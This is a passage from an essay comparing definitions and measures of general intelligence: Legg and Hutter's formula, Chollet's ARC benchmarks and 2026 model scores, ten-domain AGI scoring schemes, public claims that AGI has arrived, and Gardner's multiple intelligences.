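- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
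- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
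- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Since E is infinite, the environments can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. IQ tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour agents that also prefer the simpler explanation.

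Such bets can lose. In another of their examples, a stranger offers twenty $10 notes one at a time. The player soon learns that answering "yes" earns the note, but a "yes" to the thirteenth gets the player shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and live. But averaged over many environments, acting on observed patterns does better.

Some of the resulting rankings are easy to accept. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, since chess is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations would score higher. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It weighs every environment it might be in by simplicity and fit with experience so far, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can work out K in general, so nobody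 can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. A practical test would have to run an agent through a sample of environments and estimate the total. Legg and Veness (2011) took up this task in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and warned that it was not straightforward.

A simple example with three environments shows what the total leaves out. Suppose the shortest programs for a number game, a maze and a street market are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

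| | Number game (0.5) | Maze (0.25) | Market (0.125) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 |

A is perfect at one thing and helpless at the others, while B is mediocre at the number game and good at the rest. A family hiring someone to run its furniture shop would choose B, but the formula gives them the same intelligence.

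The tie also depends on the weights, and changing them can break it even if both agents behave exactly as before. If the maze had the 1-bit program and the number game had the 2-bit one, A would score 0.25 and B would score 0.6. If the number game kept its 1-bit program but the maze needed 3 bits and the market 4, A would still score 0.5 but B would drop to 0.35.

### The choice of reference machine

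Program length depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for mazes can describe a maze in very few bits. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a "reference machine", an idealised computer that fixes the language.

Any reference machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so the complexities measured on any two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits. This difference hardly matters for many purposes, such as describing a long book, where ten bits are negligible. But complexity is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a ten-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. They acknowledged that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

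Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad the problem could get. They took an arbitrary habit, such as doing nothing, and constructed a reference machine that puts most of the weight on one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent keeps to the habit, but if the agent ever departs from it, the reward is zero forever. An AIXI built with this machine will keep to the habit as long as it expects even a little reward from doing so. It never discovers that the threat is empty, because it would have to break the habit to find out.

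If AIXI's habit is bad enough, its score on a measure that uses an ordinary machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. If testers use the rigged machine in the measure instead, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in the 2007 sense is "entirely subjective".

Prediction doesn't have this weakness. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, but a program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence receives the correct symbol after every guess. A bad starting assumption therefore causes the predictor to make only a limited number of errors.

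It is hard to exclude such machines on the grounds that nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter themselves call their examples unnatural, but nobody has managed to define "natural". Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the calculation never settles on an answer. Requiring a short translation program to or from a standard machine doesn't help either, since someone must choose the standard, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also points out. One of Leike and Hutter's rigged machines needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, even when the threat environment has nearly all the weight that the construction allows.

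*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but raises the more basic objection that Occam's razor doesn't justify giving simpler environments more weight. A hospital that mostly treats complicated cases has no reason to care more about how an AI system performs in simple environments than in complicated ones.

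None of this refutes the one-sentence definition, but someone still has to decide which environments count and how much. Anyone who uses the formula makes that decision by choosing a programming language. A tester who wants a single number would do better to publish a list of environments and weights that others can dispute.

### Chollet's objection: skill can be bought

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that even with an agreed list of tasks, skill is poor evidence of intelligence unless one knows how the system acquired it. Developers can produce almost any level of skill at a known task, either by supplying practice data or by building their own knowledge into the program.

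Suppose two people get the same mark in an Italian exam, but one grew up in Milan and the other started learning six months ago. An employer who needs an interpreter tomorrow can treat them as equals. If the job instead requires learning Finnish by spring, the employer should prefer the second person, but couldn't tell this from the marks alone.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. The definition takes into account the range of tasks, the knowledge the system began with, the experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from anything it had encountered before. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, quotes Chollet's distinction between intelligence, "which is a process", and skill, the output of that process. One speaker likes the definition but doubts that efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence.

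Legg and Hutter had considered efficiency and deliberately left most of it out of their measure. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Their measure does reward fast learning, since an agent that learns slowly loses reward. But it makes no adjustment for what the agent knew at the start. Leike and Hutter point out that a program could score nearly as well as AIXI by storing AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period. Legg and Hutter would accept this, because a gigantic table of answers that works everywhere is highly intelligent by their definition. Chollet would say such a table has no intelligence, since it had all its skill before it started.

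### The ARC tests

Chollet's paper included a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its designers' motto is "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed outline with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume little beyond a grasp of objects, counting and simple geometry, so schooling or a huge library should be of little use.

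Spending more on computing clearly raised one model's score on the first version. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing.

ARC-AGI-2, launched in 2025, was built to resist this approach. The released version of o3 scored 3 percent. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* took such failures as strong evidence against AGI in the very near term. By December 2025 the best commercial model had reached 37.6 percent, according to ARC Prize. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 percent.

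ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to get there. Scores depend on the number of moves. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and the median number of moves among those who completed a level became the human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines beating the test as matching human efficiency, averaged over games the system has never seen.

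| | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o3 | 3% | — | — |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | — | 0.43% | — |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | — |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how models failed in May. Most often, a model correctly identified that a certain key rotated an object but then built a false theory of the game from that observation. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the adapted setup, the model needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected efficiency to keep separating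 people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from move to move, and software condenses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI argued in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, that the standard setup understated its models' abilities. ARC Prize replied that a setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since begun to publish both scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures cited in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

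ARC Prize's argument is reasonable for comparisons between companies, but the adapted setup seems fairer for comparisons with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra's detailed results support this. In the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the adapted setup, it never fell below 96.7 percent, even with the reasoning setting at "none". Much of the standard score probably reflected how well the model takes notes.

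### What the scores show on Chollet's definition

A perfect score shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind in no more moves than a person needs. This matters because sceptics had long doubted that language models could do it at all. But Chollet's definition counts more than moves within the game. *ARC-AGI-3* describes its decision to combine data, time, computing and risk into a single count of moves as "opinionated". The count starts when the game does, so it leaves out earlier preparation, just as timing candidates in the Italian exam from the moment they sat down would leave out their earlier study.

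People also come to the games with experience, including a childhood of handling objects and often many hours of video games. Nobody knows how to measure that experience and a model's training on a common scale. Developers have also known the format since March and can practise on the public games, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether a jump from under 1 percent to over 60 in four months reflects general improvement, targeted practice or both.

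Efficiency can also be measured in money. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $18,800. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed, so the same sum would have bought more than a thousand completed games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that AI systems with similar accuracy on the ARC tests also differed from one another in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Cheaper systems are catching up. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which limits computing, scored 24 percent. The 2026 winner scored 91.25 percent with open-source AI and no internet connection, according to the winning team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

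The range of tasks is narrow too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize's results table provides some evidence for this. The model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 percent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Its skill evidently did not carry over, though both tests are meant to measure the same ability.

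ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not say that Astra has it. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Both are right that the scores don't prove general intelligence. It is less clear what would prove it, if each test is replaced by a harder one as soon as models pass it. Chollet's definition at least explains why tests are replaced, because once developers know a test, they can train models to do well on it.

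### Economic value, and which goals are worth having

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition does not depend on how efficiently a system learns. A company could meet it by training a system at vast expense on one occupation after another, even if the system learned each of them slowly. Perfect scores on unfamiliar games would not be enough to meet it, as an October 2026 report by the news site EconoTimes points out. The report adds that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from real occupations.

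The Charter's definition also needs weights, which come from the market. Designing advertisements counts for a good deal, but sitting up with a sick parent counts only if somebody is paid to do it. The weights change with prices, so a machine that made translation almost free would shrink translation's share of economically valuable work. "Most" could mean most occupations or most of the wages paid, and AGI might arrive years earlier under one reading than under the other.

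All these definitions take the goals as given. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the goal comes with the environment. One environment might reward an agent for purifying a town's water and another for poisoning it. If the programs describing them are equally short, success in either adds the same amount to the agent's intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, but this refers to working out how to win a game that someone else designed.

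A low score on Legg and Hutter's measure can reflect different aims rather than a lack of ability. Leike and Hutter observe that the lowest possible score is as hard to achieve as the highest. Getting the lowest score requires an agent exactly like AIXI except that it tries to get as little reward as possible. This agent would understand every environment as well as AIXI does.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left the worth of goals out of their definition because they wanted to measure the ability to reach goals of any kind. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that this ability could be combined with almost any final goal. Aristotle called skill at reaching whatever goal one has "cleverness", and he did not think it was enough to make someone wise.

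## Intelligence as a profile of abilities summed into a score

A middle position between measuring intelligence with one number and rejecting numbers altogether is that intelligence has many parts, and that testers can measure each part and should report the results side by side. The CHC model suits this approach because it divides human ability into broad abilities, and those into narrow ones. AI researchers were slow to use it. Krakauer is surprised that they have argued about general intelligence in machines largely without reference to the research on testing people.

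*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to bring the two together. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a leading CHC theorist, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its abilities and the level of each.

Few graduates would count as "well-educated" by this standard. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and full marks require mastery of mathematics, music and much else. The standard is still one very accomplished person, not the combined expertise of everyone alive.

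### Ten domains at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten domains from the broad abilities in CHC and make each worth 10 points, so the total is a percentage.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
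| On-the-spot reasoning | problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and rearranging information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping what one has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling things fluently, without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
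| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Psychologists have spent decades building separate tests for narrow abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues turn these into tasks for machines. For "adaptation", worth one point, they use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker has to work out an unstated sorting rule after being told only "right" or "wrong" for each attempt. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, they ask whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to know that the contents have gone mouldy. For memory, they ask for an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day.

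The definition consists of such task descriptions with examples. It deliberately contains no fixed set of questions, because developers could train on them. Anyone can grade a system with the best questions available at the time, and should reword them to catch memorised answers. Two graders may therefore reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader has been reasonable.

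Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. GPT-5 could work with a very long text within one conversation, but it could not reliably carry what it had learned into the next. Users got round this by pasting in whole archives or connecting the model to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. The ARC-AGI-3 games give some support to this expectation. GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it could keep only its own notes than when it also kept its earlier reasoning, though this also shows that a better workaround can help a lot.

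The project's website still lists scores of 27 and 57 percent, but the second is for GPT-5, a model from 2025. GPT-5's zero for adaptation, for instance, is a poor guide to how well Astra adapts, since Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games from feedback alone.

### What the ten domains leave out

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave movement and touch out of the score because they want to measure the mind and not "its actuators or sensors". They also exclude the specialised know-how that makes a worker valuable, because they are asking whether an AI matches a person, not whether it can replace the workforce. They point out that an iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

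Social skill has no domain of its own either because, they say, the other domains already contain it. Empathy, in the sense of understanding what others feel, comes under common sense, reading faces under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning. These abilities cover understanding people better than dealing with them, and nothing in the ten domains requires a system to calm an angry customer or win back a supplier. They give no separate reason for not giving practical judgement a domain, beyond granting that their list is not exhaustive. The nearest items are common sense, worth 2 points, and planning, worth 1, the same as musical judgement, so the mathematician who lost the furniture shop could have scored close to 100.

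Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is also a choice. Memory accounts for 30 percent of the total because it covers three of the ten domains, while theory of mind accounts for 2 percent. The total also doesn't measure *g*, since anyone can add up ten scores for a single system even if its abilities are unrelated.

### Adding and multiplying

A system that scores 100 percent in nine domains and 0 in long-term memory storage has the same average, 90 percent, as one that scores 90 percent in all ten. But the first can't retain new information from one day to the next, while the second is slightly below the standard in every domain. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, distinguishes them. A single zero makes the product zero, so the first system gets 0 and the second gets 90 percent.

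Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same problem with their own total, warning that a system that scored 90 percent overall but had no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile with the score. Most headlines would still report only the score, so the formula for calculating it matters.

Adding the marks assumes that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Multiplying them assumes that it can't, much as Kovacs and Conway multiply the chances of success on each mental process. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, and uses a family of averages that runs from one assumption to the other:

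AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more the weakest scores count. Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 percent to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 percent to 24. The 58 percent is an earlier figure for GPT-5's plain average. By the same method, the forgetful system in the example would score about 38 and the even one 90.

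Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, because zero can't be raised to a negative power. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent, when strictly it is 0. A replacement a million times smaller would have given about 4 percent. The final figure depends less on how zeros are handled, and would drop only from 24 to about 22 percent if they counted as zeros.

Fourati supports the 24 percent figure by noting that it is much closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, which was between 10 and 18 percent depending on the version. This similarity means little, because percentages on two tests have no common unit. Models now score above 95 percent on ARC-AGI-2 without being 95 percent of the way to AGI.

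Strict formulas can also hide progress. The geometric means of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are both 0, though GPT-5 earned more than twice as many marks. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) avoids averaging across abilities. It records a system's worst result in each family of tests and sets a threshold that every family has to pass, but people can still disagree about where the thresholds should be. No formula is right for every purpose. Poor long-term memory would matter little in a system that a translation agency uses for separate documents, but it would be dangerous in a family doctor.

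### Levels, percentiles and demands

Two years earlier, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) had tried a different scheme in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, judging a system by how well it performs and across how wide a range of tasks. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one matches at least the median of adults who have the skill, and an "Expert" one reaches their 90th percentile. The top two levels, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes them, are "Virtuoso", at the 99th percentile, and "Superhuman", better than everyone.

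A general system earns a level by reaching it on *most* cognitive tasks, so a single zero doesn't lower its level. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging overall. They didn't specify how many tasks count as "most", and said that unambiguous ratings would not be possible until there was a standard set of tasks. Their scheme also has only two categories for range, "narrow" and "general". According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task a system masters.

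Shane Legg helped write both the Levels paper and its successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The successor has no total score, unlike Legg's formula with Hutter, which gave every agent a single number. It lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the rest. Social cognition includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception, so the framework covers much of what *A Definition of AGI* leaves out.

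Testers would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues consider human comparisons a weak point of earlier proposals. They suggest that a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations.

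Most people would fail to meet this standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one in eleven would be. Someone who is average overall almost always has a weakness somewhere, and a profile shows this for people as well as for machines.

So far Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only of imaginary systems. They say that good tests are lacking for social cognition, attention, learning and metacognition, the areas where a profile would add most to existing benchmarks. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as taking risks, and leave these tendencies to other tests.

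In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues start from the tasks instead. They use 18 written rubrics to describe what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding other minds. In the version described in *Scales++* (2025), a language model rates each task from 0 to 5 on each scale. A question about the dose of a medicine might get 4 for applied science and 0 for spatial navigation. An evaluator can then find the level of demand a system can handle on each scale, and use these levels to predict whether it will succeed at a task it has never tried.

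A profile that predicts which tasks a system will get right has a practical advantage over both a total and a set of percentiles, because its predictions can be tested. If they fail, the evaluator knows that something is wrong with the scales.

### Do tests built for people work on machines?

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from an hour of testing because they already know how human abilities correlate. Someone who can repeat nine digits backwards, for example, is probably better than average at reasoning too. That inference fails for a recorder, which can store thousands of digits but can't reason at all. Researchers can't assume that the same correlations hold in a language model, although they can look for them with factor analyses of AI scores. Even within working memory, GPT-5 got full marks with text, one point out of four with images and none with sound.

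In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) take the objection further by comparing models' scores on the ARC tests with their rankings on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences. Models that did better on one often did not do better on the other. The rankings also did not reliably match performance on everyday tasks such as answering questions and extracting information from text. This evidence is modest, because it consists of charts of a limited set of models, and users may prefer an answer for its tone. But they are right that a test doesn't measure general ability just because its designers say it does. They would drop the word "intelligence" and measure how broadly and reliably a system performs.

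The usual reply is that a test should measure what a system does, regardless of how it does it. Morris and colleagues make this the first of their six principles, and Burnell and colleagues adopt it too. If an assistant remembers on Friday what its user said on Monday, it makes no difference to the user whether the memory is stored in the model or in a file.

This answers the objection only for some tests. Remembering a customer's address is useful in itself, so a system that passes a fair test of it has the ability that matters. Hardly anyone needs digits repeated backwards, so that test is interesting only as a sign of some other ability. To find out whether it is a sign of the same ability in a machine, researchers have to check the machine's performance on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues concede that researchers have yet to show how their ten faculties relate to practical work.

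The principle also doesn't specify what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues would test a model together with its built-in tools. They admit that this is like calling people more intelligent once they have a calculator, so they would give the human sample the same tools. But if everyone can search the internet, a history quiz no longer measures memory.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, congratulated it on X with the words "AGI has arrived", and added that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would soon come online. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang had already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents.

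Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the AGI era was now beginning, whether people dated it from Astra, its predecessor or its successor (ASCII.jp, 2026). In an interview that week, he had been more definite: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Since neither man had named a test, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It found no generally accepted one. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. For Turing's game, the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed parts of general intelligence. Abilities spread over several systems don't show that any one of them is general, and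 the AGI Society noted that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger internal model, while Astra only formalised and checked the result.

By some definitions, AGI had arrived three years before the announcement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. By other definitions, the announcement was premature. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Marcus responded to Huang by pointing to ten varied tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed, of which an AI should complete at least eight. Hendrycks and colleagues, who had thought a score of 100 percent unlikely within a year, would want to know how much Astra remembers from one day to the next.

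Morris and colleagues had rated several of these definitions on their own scale, placing Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at "Emerging", the first level, and the one in OpenAI's Charter closest to "Virtuoso", the fourth. Brockman's claim is true if he meant Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, which ChatGPT also met. To meet his own company's definition, Astra would have to match the top 1 percent of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and none of the results the AGI Society lists shows that it does. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), Brockman also said that judgement, taste and deciding what is good or bad still need people.

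## Practical, social and emotional competence as intelligence

Howard Gardner, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, thinks intelligence tests favour one kind of mind, which he calls the mind of the future law professor. In his short introduction to the subject, *In a Nutshell*, he asks readers to forget the usual idea of intelligence and look at human abilities as a visitor from Mars might. The visitor would probably notice the brilliant chess player, the world-class violinist and the champion athlete. Gardner asks why the tests fail to pick these people out if they are intelligent in what they do, and what explains their feats if they aren't.

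People can fail on paper at something they do well elsewhere. This is a more awkward problem for the tests than their failure to find violinists, which a defender could say they were never meant to do. In 1985 Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann described five children who sold food on the streets of Recife in Brazil. The researchers posed as customers. A twelve-year-old boy selling coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each worked out in his head that four would cost 140. When the researchers later gave him 35 × 4 as a written sum, he answered 200, because he added the carried 2 before multiplying instead of after. The five children got 98 percent of the street problems right but only 37 percent of the bare sums.

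Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg (2002), in *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence*, collect similar cases. Grocery shoppers who could find the best value per unit did less well on a written maths test. Racetrack gamblers used complicated reasoning to predict the odds, and their success at this was unrelated to their IQ, though that study had only thirty men. These cases show that a written test can miss an ability someone has, but they don't yet show a separate kind of intelligence, since years of practice at one task might be enough to explain the gamblers' skill. To find out, a researcher would have to test how quickly they learned a different task.

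Gardner gives the example of people who, after losing their frontal lobes, can no longer show initiative or solve new problems, yet still have an IQ close to genius level. He blames tests that reward stored knowledge. In 1995, John Duncan and colleagues supported this explanation by finding that patients with frontal damage and high IQs did much worse on Cattell's Culture Fair Test, which uses unfamiliar pattern puzzles. A better choice of test might therefore have detected the problem, so the example counts against some IQ tests more than against testing in general.

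### Gardner's multiple intelligences

Gardner (2011), in *Frames of Mind*, a book first published in 1983, proposed that people have several intelligences that are fairly independent of one another. To be a candidate, an ability has to help people solve real problems and find new ones, and at least some cultures have to value it. Gardner then looks for eight signs. Musical ability, one of his clearest cases, shows how they work:

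- Brain damage can remove the ability or spare it on its own. Some patients lose their musical ability, a condition called amusia.
- Some people have it to an exceptional degree, or have little else. Yehudi Menuhin was performing internationally by the age of ten, and some autistic children play beautifully but can't otherwise communicate.
- It has a core operation, such as sensitivity to the relations between pitches.
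- It develops through recognisable stages, from a baby's first singing to the work of a composer.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history, for which Gardner points to birdsong.
- Experiments show that it works separately, for instance because a task that uses it doesn't interfere with other tasks.
- Tests of it correlate more with one another than with tests of other abilities.
- People can express it in a system of symbols, such as musical notation.

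A candidate intelligence doesn't need to meet all eight of Gardner's criteria. He admits that there is no fixed procedure for weighing them, and that choosing an intelligence is more like "an artistic judgment" than a scientific assessment. His 1983 list had seven intelligences.

| Intelligence | Core ability | People who have a lot of it |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | sensitivity to the meaning, order and sound of words | poets |
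| Logical-mathematical | seeing patterns and testing hypotheses | scientists |
| Musical | hearing pitch, rhythm and tone | composers |
| Spatial | seeing accurately and transforming images in the mind | sculptors |
| Bodily-kinesthetic | controlling and imitating movement | dancers, athletes |
| Interpersonal | noticing differences among other people | political leaders, skilled parents |
| Intrapersonal | access to one's own feelings | novelists such as Proust |

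He later added a naturalist intelligence, for telling apart kinds of plants and animals, and has considered an existential one, for thinking about life's biggest questions.

The philosopher John White doubts that Gardner's selection of intelligences is scientific at all. Gardner rejects the ability to recognise faces, although it seems to have its own area of the brain, because he thinks cultures don't value it highly. In *Illusory Intelligences?*, White (2008) replies that social life would hardly be possible without it, and asks why Gardner never considered skill at finding food or bringing up children. White also finds no reason for using these eight criteria rather than others. Gardner answers that any list of criteria invites a demand for criteria for choosing them, and that a critic should offer a better list. His answer is partly fair, because a hypothesis can come from anywhere, but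 it then has to be tested against something other than its author's judgement.

Gardner gave factor analysis a small role because he accepted Gould's argument that *g* depends on the choice of axes, so Carroll's answer to Gould applies to him too. His complaint about paper-and-pencil tests was a better reason. Written questions about social skill partly measure reading, so the scores will correlate with vocabulary even if social skill itself does not. He wanted "intelligence-fair" tests, which would measure spatial intelligence, for example, by having people find their way around unfamiliar terrain or remember how the furniture was arranged in a room they had just left.

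Gardner once considered building such tests for every intelligence and calculating the correlations between them. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2004), he explains that he gave up the idea because it would be extremely difficult and might lead to new ways of labelling children. Gardner and Moran (2006), in *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, compare the theory to evolution and plate tectonics, which also gained support gradually from many kinds of evidence. In the same year, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests all loaded substantially on a general factor, while the bodily and musical tests loaded less. Gardner could object that these tests were not intelligence-fair either. Still, his claim that the intelligences are largely independent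 has the least support of any part of his theory, and he has chosen not to collect the evidence that would help it most.

### Intelligence or talent?

People can recognize a gifted dancer without a theory, so calling the gift an intelligence may only rename it. In *Multiple Intelligences*, Gardner (2011) grants that the name mattered and is confident that a book called "Seven Talents" would have received less attention.

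Gardner still defends the name "intelligences." In *A “Smart” Lexicon*, he argues that no principle separates talents from intelligences, so we should call all high abilities talents, including verbal and mathematical ones, or call them all intelligences. In the ASCD interview *The First Seven. . . and the Eighth*, he says he is happy to call music a talent as long as people stop calling any human ability "intelligent."

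This argument works well against people who rank words and numbers above music out of habit. It works less well against defenders of *g*, because they follow a principle. They count an ability as a sign of intelligence to the extent that it correlates with other mental abilities, as vocabulary strongly does. If dancing had a loading of 0.8 on *g*, they would have to count it too. Gardner mainly disagrees with them about whether *g* deserves this importance. He suspects it may reflect motivation or skill in following instructions as much as intellect.

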